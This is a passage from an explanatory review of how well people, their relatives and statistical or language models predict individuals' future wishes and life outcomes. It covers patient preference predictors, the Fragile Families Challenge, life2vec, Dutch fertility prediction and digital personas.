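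These figures measure different things. Researchers tested people's earlier answers against their later ones, but tested relatives' and models' predictions only against what the person thought at the time. Suppose a relative correctly predicts 68% of a woman's present answers to yes-or-no questions, and 20% of those answers will have changed by the time she falls ill. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the relative's guesses will match her later wishes 61% of the time, and her own directive will match them 80% of the time. A relative who has watched her cope with the illness may guess more accurately. But on present evidence, a patient's own recent, relevant statement predicts later wishes better than relatives or computer models do, so their predictions are most useful when there is no such statement.

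### Objections to the predictors

Critics argue that predicting a patient's wishes from her race, age or income fails to respect her autonomy even if the prediction is correct. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a medical decision should rest on the patient's own values, not on what similar people want. Training a predictor on the patient's own words partly meets this objection. Before they built their own predictor, Starke and Ralf Jox objected that a language model would still not grasp the patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that someone who knows whether their grandfather wanted treatment can respect his wish without knowing why he held it. That seems right when the wish is known, but when it is only a guess, knowing the reasons helps a family judge whether the guess applies to the case in front of them.

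Families also have a claim to be involved that doesn't depend on how accurately they predict the patient's wishes. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that patients want to receive the treatments they would choose, but also to spare their relatives distress and keep them involved. Most of the experienced surrogates interviewed for that study supported using a predictor if it improved accuracy. Doctors could suggest the predicted treatment as a default and leave relatives free to object.

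A more practical difficulty is that a model can learn a pattern in its training data without learning what caused it. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained on hospital records could treat a patient's fear of neglect as a wish for every possible treatment. Surveys avoid some of this problem, but the wishes they record may rest on mistaken beliefs. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. Directives and relatives can pass on the same mistake, but a doctor can correct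 a relative in conversation.

Personal data also introduce distortions. People write social media posts for an audience, and a model with too little data about a patient may default to the most common view in its original training text. Starke and Jox worried that the model would then override the wishes of patients with unusual views, who most need an individual prediction.

None of these methods can be checked directly, since an unconscious patient can't confirm a guess, and one who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before they lose capacity, which would at least test a predictor on people who are already ill. They also like other ethicists' suggestion that the model draft a directive for people to correct while they still can. Patients could then remove errors about their present views, but a healthy person checking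 the draft would still have to imagine being ill.

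## Ways to improve a self-forecast

People can forecast their own future by taking an inside view, based on their plans, their feelings and what they can imagine of the life ahead, or an outside view, based on how things turned out for people in a similar position. The surgical trainee takes an inside view when she pictures herself operating at 40, and an outside view when she finds out how many of the people who began surgical training 14 years ago still enjoy surgery.

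People's forecasts for themselves can differ greatly from their forecasts for people in general. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, describes a survey by Baker and Emery of 137 people applying for a marriage licence. They estimated correctly that half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance at zero. Some doubtless had a lower risk than average, but even half the average risk is a one-in-four chance of divorce.

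### Asking someone who has been there

In 2009, Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested a single stranger's report as a simple kind of outside view. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes how 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before predicting how much they would enjoy the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. After each woman made her prediction, the researchers gave her the information she hadn't seen, so all the women knew the same things before their dates.

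The women who had seen the stranger's rating made errors 49% smaller, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009). Yet 75% of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide to the date they had just had, and 84% said the same about a future date. The sample was tiny, with only 25 women according to the abstract reprinted in Bownds's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), presumably because that number leaves out the first woman to meet each man, who supplied the rating.

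In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story and then learned that a fellow student had used it to assign them an unflattering personality type. Before getting this result, some students read descriptions of the possible types and predicted how they would feel. Others made their prediction knowing only how one other student had felt about the same result. The second group's errors were 63% smaller.

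Other people's reports of an experience can help because they reflect parts of it that the forecaster overlooks. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) describes a study in which people received a prize and then did a tedious task. The researchers told a second group that they would do the same. Some of this group also learned what the prize was, and they predicted their feelings badly, arguably because they pictured the prize and didn't anticipate how the task would make them feel. Others learned only how an earlier participant had felt, and they predicted their feelings accurately.

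Using other people's ratings to predict one's own enjoyment can be less accurate than imagining the experience when tastes differ widely. If people's enjoyment of something varies around an average with standard deviation *d*, a woman who uses one stranger's rating as her forecast will have a typical (root-mean-square) error of √2 × *d*, because either of them may be unusual. If her own imagination is typically off by 20 points out of 100, the stranger's rating is more accurate when *d* is 10, with an error of about 14, but less accurate when *d* is 20, with an error of about 28. Averaging ten strangers' ratings would reduce the 28 to 21, but adding more strangers would not bring it below 20, because her own taste may still differ from the average.

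Gilbert and his colleagues acknowledged this limit and said they could not tell which situation is more typical of everyday life. People presumably differ more in how much they enjoy being a surgeon or a parent than in how they feel about a five-minute date. Asking people with similar tastes should help, though perhaps less than one would think. Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues (2015) found in *Predicting what we will like* that knowing a stranger's reaction was sometimes as useful as knowing a friend's. It matters more to ask a fair sample of people. The surgeons the trainee meets at work are the ones who stayed, so she also needs to hear from those who left.

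People also discount such reports once they know what the event is. Walsh and Ayton asked 591 people, mostly students, to predict how happy they would be after a year with kidney disease. Patients had rated their own happiness at an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9. People who saw only a description of the illness and its treatment predicted the least happiness. Those who also saw the patients' average rating predicted more, and those who saw only the rating predicted the most, though still less than 6.5. The 6.5 that Walsh and Ayton treated as the right answer came from only ten patients, and a 21-year-old student might be correct that she would be less happy on dialysis than they were.

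### What other people can see

Friends can supply an outside view. Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross studied 74 students who had been in a relationship for at least six months, and asked the students, their roommates and their parents whether it would last. Six months and a year later, the roommates' predictions had proved the most accurate and the students' the least, according to the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997). The students had focused on the good things about the relationship. But even researchers still find it hard to predict what will happen to a specific couple, as Gordon, Thorson and colleagues point out in *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting*.

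Nicholas Epley and David Dunning compared people's predictions about their own conduct with their predictions about their peers. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results:

| | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

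In the voting study, each peer made a prediction about one student after reading a little about that student's interest in the election. These figures show only that people are too optimistic about themselves on average. In another voting study, people's own predictions correlated 0.51 with whether they voted, and predictions by peers who knew five facts about them correlated 0.48. People therefore predicted who would vote about as well as their peers did, and their main mistake was to overestimate their chance of voting. Someone who knows this can start with her own forecast and lower it. For example, if 90% of a group say they will vote and 61% of the group do, those who said yes had at most a 68% chance of voting on average.

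Dunning thinks people mispredict their own behavior because they give too much weight to their intentions. Students predicting their own exam results relied on the score they were aiming for, but for someone else's result they relied on that person's past marks, which worked better. People also think circumstances affect others more than themselves. Students in one study said they were about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether alone or in a group, but expected being in a group to reduce other people's rate of helping from 72% to 50%. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% helped when in a group.

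Colleagues may also help surgical residents predict their own performance. Dunning cites a study in which ratings by supervisors and peers predicted residents' final exam results better than the residents' own ratings did.

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, proposed that people judge their own less visible traits, such as neuroticism, more accurately than others do, and that others are more accurate about traits that are flattering or embarrassing to have. Vazire writes for the Association for Psychological Science that people's views of their own intelligence and looks had almost no relationship to reality, while their friends and relatives rated them generously but ranked them in roughly the right order. Relatives are only moderately good at guessing what treatment a patient would want, perhaps partly because much of the answer depends on private fears and hopes.

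Vazire, however, compared judgements of what people are like now. A woman who knows better than anyone how anxious she is today may still be wrong about how anxious a new job will make her. The blog post *The Impressive Power of a Stranger’s Advice* describes an experiment by McConnell and colleagues (2011) in which observers, going by people's faces, predicted those people's enjoyment better than the people themselves did.

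### Expecting others to change more

If people are more realistic about others than about themselves, they might improve a long-range forecast by first imagining how someone else will change. In *You’ll change more than I will*, Renoult, Kopp and colleagues asked 134 students, aged 19 on average, to rate from 1 to 7 how much they liked 12 things associated with the young, such as adventure holidays, and 12 associated with the old, such as playing bridge. The students also predicted their own ratings at 70, and estimated how a typical person of their age and sex and a typical 70-year-old would rate the same things.

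| | Self now | Self at 70 | Peer now | Peer at 70 | A 70-year-old today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things associated with the young | 4.88 | 3.34 | 5.56 | 3.31 | 2.57 |
| Things associated with the old | 3.81 | 4.52 | 3.58 | 4.86 | 5.40 |

The students expected their own liking for youthful things to fall by 1.54 points and a peer's to fall by 2.25. They also expected a peer's liking for things like bridge to grow more than their own. Renoult and colleagues suggest that people might make better decisions if they pictured a typical peer's future, or an older person's present life, before picturing their own future.

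They did not test this, and their figures give mixed support. The students were one another's peers, so if they had judged each other correctly, the average ratings for self and peer would have been about the same. But they rated a peer's current liking for youthful things 0.68 points above their own. Their forecasts of that liking at age 70 were almost identical for self and peer, so the larger change they expected in peers came entirely from the higher starting point. The students may have exaggerated how typical their peers were.

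What 70-year-olds like today is also not a reliable guide to what a student will like at 70. Renoult and colleagues doubt that the students were allowing for differences between generations, because they would then have expected lower ratings for everything. But a student who thinks people keep the tastes of their youth would predict more pop music and less bridge than among today's 70-year-olds, as these students did.

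### Training the imagination

Psychologists have also tried to improve the inside view. One method is to have people imagine the rest of the day on which an event will fall, but with the football fans, the gain in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance. According to Walsh and Ayton's summary of several trials, such exercises have had little effect on predictions about illness. Exercises that drew people's attention to how they would adapt did reduce the bias, which suggests that people forget adaptation more than they forget the rest of their lives. However, these trials compared healthy people's predictions with patients' ratings and didn't follow anyone into illness. In a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, investigators who favour borrowing other people's experience call the results of trying to improve imagination "disappointing".

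Recalling how much they have changed might help people who expect too little change, but it is unlikely to help them predict the direction of change. The American panel members predicted roughly the right amount of change in their life satisfaction, but their forecasts were still less accurate than a forecast of no change. Memory is also unreliable. The older adults wrongly thought they had always held their current views on life support. A written record is safer, but the gym members' attendance graphs improved their forecasts only when the members were also warned about other people's optimism and asked to work out their own average. This is some of the best evidence for any remedy, because the researchers could compare the forecasts with actual visits.

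Averaging the forecasts a person makes on different days should reduce random error but does not reduce any constant bias. If each forecast has a bias *b* and an independent random error with standard deviation *s*, the average of *n* forecasts has a typical error of √(*b*² + *s*²/*n*). For example, gym members who expected 11.5 visits and made about 7 would gain little from averaging ten forecasts.

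Averaging should help more if the forecasts are made in different states. When the office workers chose a snack for a time when they would be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy one, compared with 56% of those who were full. The average, 67%, is closer to the hungry workers' 78% than the full workers' 56% is, but having everyone choose when hungry would have been closer still.

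For the same reason, waiting for a calmer state helps only if the person will be calm when the choice takes effect. The heroin patients who had just had a dose were calmer, but they undervalued a dose they would receive when they were craving it. A trainee deciding on a career after an exhilarating week in theatre should wait, because most weeks of her working life will be ordinary. These conclusions are inferences from experiments on projection bias, not results of trials in which people waited, forecast again and later reported how things had turned out.

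### Talking to an older self

Other exercises aim to make people feel closer to their future selves, a feeling the psychologist Hal Hershfield and others call future self-continuity. *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. People who wrote letters to or from a future self felt better immediately afterwards. Students who wrote to their future self and then wrote a reply from it reported more career planning than those who only wrote to it. People who met an aged version of themselves in virtual reality became more willing to wait for a larger sum of money. Bank customers who saw aged pictures of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account.

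These exercises changed moods and choices. Saving more may well be wise, but someone can do it without having a better idea of what she will want at 65.

Pataranutaporn, Hershfield and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-3.5, an early language model, that played the user at age 60. Users aged 18 to 30 described their lives and hopes for the future, and uploaded a photograph for the system to age. They then chatted with it for 10 to 30 minutes. Of the trial's 344 participants, 73 used this chatbot. The others talked to an ordinary chatbot, answered the questions about their lives without chatting, or did neither.

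On seven-point scales, anxiety fell by 0.68 points among those who talked to the chatbot simulating their older self and by 0.12 among those who talked to the ordinary chatbot, a difference that was just short of statistically significant. It rose by 0.21 among those who did neither activity. Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points with the older self, by 0.22 with the questions alone and hardly at all with the ordinary chatbot. Optimism and concern for future consequences did not differ reliably between the groups. The participants answered immediately after the session, so it is unknown how long the effects lasted.

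The researchers did not measure whether the chatbot improved anyone's forecasts, and there is reason to doubt that it would. Its account of life at 60 came from the user's own hopes, so the conversation presented the user's inside view as if it were someone's experience. In the researchers' example, a user who wanted to teach biology in Boston would talk to a retired biology teacher with happy memories of the classroom. The researchers also told the model that the older self was successful.

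Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest that their chatbot, which plays the user's 60-year-old self, may counter the end-of-history illusion because users saw that their lives could change a good deal while their values stayed the same. But the largest rise on the continuity scale was in how similar users felt to their 60-year-old selves, which is the wrong direction for people who already expect too little change. The chatbot would be a better guide if its story were based on what happened to people who had the same hopes at 25. For a user who hopes to teach, that would include people who gave up teaching.

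## Machine prediction of life trajectories

A trainee who asks ten surgeons how they like their work gets a rough outside view. A statistical model can draw on thousands of lives. Researchers have tested how well such models predict what will happen to a particular person.

In these tests, researchers take a group of people they have followed for years and split it in two. They train a model to predict the later outcomes of people in the first part from their early records. They then give the model only the early records of the second part, called the holdout set, and compare its predictions with what happened. Researchers use new people for the test because a flexible enough model can fit the people it was trained on by memorising chance details of their lives.

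Researchers also compare the model with a simple benchmark. Meteorologists call the improvement over a benchmark "skill". One of their benchmarks is the no-change baseline, the forecast that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's.

Many of these studies score predictions with R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

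A model that predicts perfectly has an R² of 1, one that does no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0, and one that does worse has a negative R². When R² is low, the typical (root-mean-square) error shrinks by an even smaller percentage than R² suggests. For example, an R² of 0.19 means that the mean squared error is 19% smaller than it would be from guessing the average, but the typical error is only 10% smaller, because √0.81 is 0.9.

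### The Fragile Families Challenge

The Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, formerly called the Fragile Families study, follows children born in large American cities between 1998 and 2000, many of them to unmarried mothers. Researchers collected data at birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and others used the data for a competition, the Fragile Families Challenge. Entrants received 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9, and had to predict outcomes at age 15. They could see those outcomes for half the families. According to *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), the organisers used another 530 families to give feedback during the competition and kept 1,591 for final scoring.

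Two of the six outcomes were the child's average school grades and "grit", a questionnaire measure of perseverance. Two more were whether the household suffered material hardship, such as going hungry or failing to pay bills, and whether it was evicted. The last two were whether the main carer lost a job and whether they took part in job training.

Hundreds of researchers in 160 teams submitted models, and none of the models predicted any outcome well. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) reports a best holdout R² of 0.19 for grades. The best R² was also about 0.2 for material hardship, but only about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. The winning models were only modestly better than a linear regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

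In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, in case the six outcomes had been unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome, using 17 types of method that ranged from regression to neural networks. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the selected model did no better than guessing the average.

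A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's biological parents were married to each other, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. But even when predictions were fairly good, complex models were little better than simple ones. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with a regression on a single variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01 across all outcomes and 0.06 among the most predictable tenth. The gain for height was 0.29, but a regression on two variables, sex and height at age 9, predicted height at 15 about as well as the winning model did.

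Outcomes about only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those about only the child. Scales that combine several questions were also more predictable than other outcomes (0.06 against 0.02), as expected if noise in single answers causes some of the error. These figures come from half the families, and the researchers are keeping the other half to check their results.

### Why the predictions failed

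Lundberg and colleagues divide prediction error into two parts. Let *y* be a child's grades and *f* the model's prediction, and let *m* be the true average for all children who have exactly the same survey record. Then, averaged over many children,

(*y* − *f*)² = (*y* − *m*)² + (*f* − *m*)²

The first term on the right is irreducible error, which comes from children with identical records getting different grades. The second is learning error, which comes from the model's prediction differing from the true average for children with the same record. Suppose that children with a certain record average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and the model predicts 3.2 for all of them. Irreducible error is 0.7² = 0.49 and learning error is (3.2 − 3.0)² = 0.04, so a perfect learning method would reduce the total only from 0.53 to 0.49.

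"Irreducible" here means that the error could not be reduced with the available data. To find out where it came from, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best model predicted. One boy, whom they call Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. In the term for which the study recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15, and he got 1.75. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

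No survey at age 9 could have recorded what Charles would do in the basement years later. Other causes were already present at 9 but were left out of the survey or measured crudely. No question covered the neighbour who got one girl ready for school every morning. Another girl answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option, but the two had physical fights. More or better questions could have reduced these errors.

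However, extra questions make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 pieces of information were only a yes or a no, there would be far more possible records than people who have ever lived, so a model can't learn the average outcome for each kind of child by finding other children with the same record. Studying more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error.

The interviews can't show how much each cause contributed, because the families were explaining events they already knew about, and a child with the same distractions might have got good grades. The account does show which limits also apply to self-forecasts. At 9, Charles knew more about his home than the survey recorded, but he couldn't have foreseen the basement either.

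### Danish lives as sequences of events

Survey researchers see a family every few years, whereas government registers can record a job change or a hospital visit to the day. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) argued in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that such detail makes accurate individual predictions possible. Their model, life2vec, uses Danish records of work, income and health from 2008 to 2015.

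The researchers treat each life as a text. They turn every record into a short "sentence" of codes for details such as a job, town, income level or diagnosis, along with the date and the person's age. They then put the sentences in chronological order. The vocabulary has about 2,000 codes, including 100 for income levels.

Life2vec is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Its representation of each item depends on the items around it. The researchers first trained it to fill in hidden codes from the rest of a person's record and to detect when events were out of order. During this stage, the model arranged the 100 income codes from lowest to highest, although nothing in the codes gave their order. The researchers then trained it further to predict a particular outcome.

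The main test was to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the four years after 1 January 2016. News reports described the model as 78% accurate. That figure is easy to misread because few people of that age die in any year, so a forecast that everyone will survive is already very accurate, as Salganik points out in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*

The 78% is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths the model predicted and the share of survivors it classified correctly. Deaths and survivals therefore count equally, however rare deaths are, and predicting that everyone will survive scores 50%. If 200 of 10,000 people die within four years and the model classifies 78.8% of each group correctly, it predicts 158 of the deaths. It also wrongly predicts that 2,078 survivors will die, so only 7% of the deaths it predicts occur.

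The model can still be useful for ranking people by risk. The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* scores models by roughly the chance that they give a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who died than to one who didn't. Life2vec scored 0.845, compared with 0.650 for a model that used only age and sex. An older type of neural network scored 0.834 on the same sequences, so most of the gain came from the detailed records and not from the transformer. Savcisens and colleagues also looked at the five deaths closest to the group with the lowest predicted risk. They considered all five (two accidents, two cancers and a heart attack) hard to foresee from such records.

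They then trained life2vec to predict how people answered ten questionnaire items on extraversion, such as whether they usually make the first move in social situations. They scored it with a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All ten scores were below 0.25, and for one item, about making friends in a new place, the model did not do significantly better than chance. The results show that work and health records contain a little information about personality. The researchers did not test whether the model can predict how a person's personality will change.

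### Predicting births in the Netherlands

The Challenge entrants predicted school grades and life2vec predicted deaths, so comparing their results can't show whether life2vec did better because of its data, its method or an easier outcome. The Dutch competition PreFer (Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands) allowed a fairer comparison, because researchers tried many methods on the same outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

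The 147 participants had to predict which people aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. They all used survey panel data on health, values, relationships and plans to have children. The data included 987 people with known outcomes for training and 395 for testing. A smaller group of teams also used government registers of the whole population, with about four million people for training.

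The organisers scored the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. F1 is low if either is low. The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59.

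| Prediction based on | Survey data (F1) | Register data (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, children, partner and education | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Stated plans for children only | 0.64 | Not in the registers |
| life2vec, retrained | Not tested | 0.57 |
| A large language model, retrained | Not tested | 0.57 |
| Best model (decision trees) | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

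Both winners were ensembles of decision trees, an established method that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules. On the register data, neither life2vec nor the language model beat them. Combining the best models didn't help, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child.

The two columns are not directly comparable, because 22% of the survey sample had a child but only 15% of the register sample did, and births are easier to predict by this measure when they are more common. When Sivak and colleagues matched the rates, the best survey model's score fell to 0.63, still slightly above the register model's 0.59, although the survey model was trained on about a thousand people and the register model on millions. The survey model also made smaller errors when they tested both on the same people.

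Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. Predictions based only on whether and when someone intended to have children had an F1 of 0.64, and only 38% of the submitted survey models beat that score. Removing this variable from two strong models substantially reduced their performance, so the survey's other questions could not replace it. A stated plan to have a child is partly a forecast of one's own behavior, and here it added information missing from years of official records.

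The table probably makes the simple benchmarks look worse than they are. A model produces a probability, which counts as a predicted birth if it reaches a chosen threshold. The organisers set this threshold at 50% for the benchmarks, while several teams chose whatever threshold gave them the best F1. When only 15% of people have a child, a sensible forecast based on age and family situation may rarely reach 50%, so a lower threshold might have narrowed the gap.

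The ceilings in the table are estimates of how well anyone could predict births, given the role of chance in reproduction. The researchers simulated a population in which everyone who had a partner and wanted a child tried continuously to conceive. Chance determined when they conceived, whether the pregnancy lasted and whose contraception failed. Even a model given everyone's age, partnership status and intentions could not predict every birth. The range depends on the share of births that result from failed contraception, which the researchers varied from 1% to 17%.

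The true ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation assumes that nobody's intentions change in three years and that couples always agree, and it leaves out chance in finding a partner or keeping a job. But the best models score well below even the lower estimates, so better data or methods might still help. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people who had both kinds of data. Training on more people would not help much by itself, since the register model hardly improved beyond about 100,000 training cases.

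### Official records as text for language models

Life2vec was trained only on Danish records, so it had to learn from them what a nurse or a mortgage is, which a language model trained on ordinary text has already learned. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) therefore proposes turning a person's administrative records into a written life history that a language model can process. This would also preserve details that are hard to fit into a row of numbers. The paper presents its first attempt as a starting point and leaves open how much the approach will add.

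In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to panel surveys, which usually have too few participants to train a transformer from scratch. They wrote each life event as a short structured record and trained an existing language model with 24 billion parameters on 18 kinds of task, covering prediction, robustness and reasoning. Users can ask the model to connect a person's early life to a given outcome in old age. Its answers may give researchers ideas, but a plausible story about how someone reached an outcome is not evidence that the outcome was predictable.

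The most direct test of a language model so far was in the Dutch competition, where one used life histories turned into text and competed with other methods on the same people. It nearly matched the winner, and language models have improved a great deal since the competition took place in 2024. Cantrell and colleagues also tested only well-established methods, leaving out newer ones such as TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from many kinds of table. Such models may reduce learning error, but they can't use information that nobody recorded or that did not yet exist.

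### Events are not wants

None of the main tests measured whether a model could forecast what someone would later value. Nearly all the results concern events, circumstances or performance, such as deaths, births, income, eviction and grades. The exceptions are grit and extraversion, which are traits. Plans for children come closest to preferences, but PreFer's participants used them to predict births and did not try to predict the plans.

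Life events can be a poor sign of what people want. An estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, and some couples who want a child don't have one. In the PreFer survey, 12 of 337 partnered women who said they expected no more children had a child within three years. A model could predict all these births correctly and still be wrong about what the women wanted. Income is fairly predictable, but that may be because people stay in similar jobs whether or not they like them.

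Failure to predict life events doesn't show that values are unpredictable. Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.44 between Dutch adults' values measured 12 years apart. A regression on the first answer alone would therefore have an R² of about 0.19 (0.44 squared). That equals the best score for predicting school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, over a period twice as long and with one piece of information instead of thousands. But the first answer gives little idea of whose values would change.

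A model trained on employment records might correctly predict that a young surgeon will leave surgery by 40, because many surgeons with similar hours at similar hospitals did. The records would not show whether those surgeons had stopped enjoying operations, moved for a partner's job, or wanted to stay but failed to get a permanent post.

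## Models against people's own forecasts

A 26-year-old choosing a career would benefit from consulting a model about what she will want at 40 only if it can predict this better than she can. Most studies of life-event prediction compared models with one another, so they don't show whether a model can do this. Researchers have to test a model's forecasts against people's own to find out.

### What a fair contest needs

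In a fair comparison, the model and the person both predict how the person will answer a particular question on a particular later date. They make their predictions on the same day, so that the model can't use later news. Researchers have to ask the person to predict her later answer, because asking only what she wants now measures the no-change baseline. The comparison should include that baseline as a third forecast.

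Researchers also need to score predictions separately for people who changed and people who stayed the same. Suppose 100 people say whether they would move abroad for work, and five years later 80 give the same answer and 20 the opposite one. A baseline that predicts no change is right about 80 people. A model that correctly picks out 10 of the 20 who changed, but wrongly expects 10 of the others to change, is also right about 80. Their overall accuracy is the same, although only the model identified anyone who changed. Scoring only the people who changed would also be misleading, since a model that predicted change for everyone would be right about all 20 of them and wrong about the other 80. Some of the 20 may have answered carelessly one time or the other, so researchers also need a retest after a short interval to estimate how many really changed.

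No published study seems to meet all these conditions for preferences or values. A few come close for events.

### Jobs, votes and births

van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Re-Employment*, asked 1,158 newly unemployed Germans how likely they were to find a job within six months. Caseworkers at the employment agency made their own predictions. The third forecaster was a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, which the researchers trained on official records of people who had become unemployed a year earlier.

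Just over 53% of the participants found a job. The random forest's predictions were correct for 64.7% of all participants, the participants' own for 63.0% and the caseworkers' for 59.7%, and none of these differences is statistically significant. The no-change baseline, which predicts that everyone would stay unemployed, would have been correct for about 47%. The participants were too optimistic, with nearly 80% giving themselves a better than even chance of finding a job and 48% saying they were certain to find one.

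The participants' forecasts still contained information that the official records lacked. The most accurate rule predicted a job only when both the person and the random forest expected one, and it was right 66.2% of the time. The researchers derived this rule from the same people they tested it on, so it would probably do slightly worse with others. Combining the two forecasts helped, perhaps partly because people know things the agency does not, such as whether they have an interview next week.

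Records of past voting predicted turnout better than people's own forecasts did. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) compared 29,403 interviews conducted before three American elections with official records of who voted. The table gives R² for the job study and pseudo-R², a similar measure of fit, for the elections. The election figures also account for age and sex.

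| Outcome | Own forecast | Records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a job, Germany | 7.6% | 8.4% | 13.0% |
| Voting, US presidential election, 2008 | 4.0% | 10.8% | 12.3% |
| Voting, New Jersey, 2009 | 3.5% | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| Voting, Wisconsin recall elections, 2011 | 13.6% | 18.1% | 22.1% |

In all three elections, past voting predicted turnout more accurately than people's own forecasts did. The forecasts were least accurate when people predicted a change from their past behavior. In New Jersey, 5,874 people who had voted in neither of two earlier elections said they would vote this time, but only 40% did. Another 122 had voted in both and said they would not vote, but 66% of them did. For both groups, the no-change baseline was right more often than their forecasts. The forecasts still had some predictive value. Among people who had voted in neither election, 40% of those who said they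 would vote did so, compared with 24% of those who said they would not.

Reminding people of their past voting did not make their forecasts more accurate. In Wisconsin, the interviewers asked some people whether they had voted in a recent election before asking whether they would vote in the next one, and asked others in the opposite order. In each group, about 80% of the forecasts were correct. However, Rogers's *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* reports that some callers could tell which of the people promising to vote were unlikely to do so.

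The models' advantage looks clearer in the Dutch fertility competition, although the best survey model used people's stated plans for children as one of its inputs. Sivak and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for that model's F1 at 0.68 to 0.83, above the 0.64 for predictions based on the plans alone. This shows that a model can improve on stated plans by adding the rest of the survey, but not that it could do without the plans.

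New jobs, votes and births are also events, not preferences.

### Digital personas

A digital persona is a language model given facts or past answers about a real person and asked to answer as that person would. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) built personas of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. The personas matched people's answers to General Social Survey questions about 69% of the time. Asked again two weeks later, the same people repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second and reported that the personas were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Toubia and colleagues (2025) found similar rates in *Twin-2K-500*, a study of about 2,000 Americans who answered more than 500 questions. Their personas matched about 72% of answers, and people repeated about 82% of their own.

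Dividing by people's own consistency sensibly allows for noise, but the 85% is easy to misread. The 81% is in effect the no-change baseline over two weeks, and the personas fell 12 points short of it. Copying a person's earlier answer to a question would therefore work better than asking the persona. Personas are more useful for questions the person hasn't been asked. To predict answers to such questions, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, adjust a language model slightly for each person, using a few dozen of their other answers from the same survey. Like tests of the patient preference predictors, these studies show how well a model predicts what someone thinks now.

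*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a Dutch study, comes closer to forecasting. It used the panel that supplied the fertility competition's survey data. In one of two tests, the researchers took 500 people's answers to one-off surveys from before 2023 and had language models predict the same people's answers to the panel's regular questionnaires in 2023. GPT-5.4 with no personal information matched 47.8% of the answers. The best persona matched 53.6%, using Gemini 3 Flash with a summary of the person's past answers and the answers most closely related to each question. Part of that difference comes from switching models, since GPT-5.4 with the same kind of information reached 53.1% at most.

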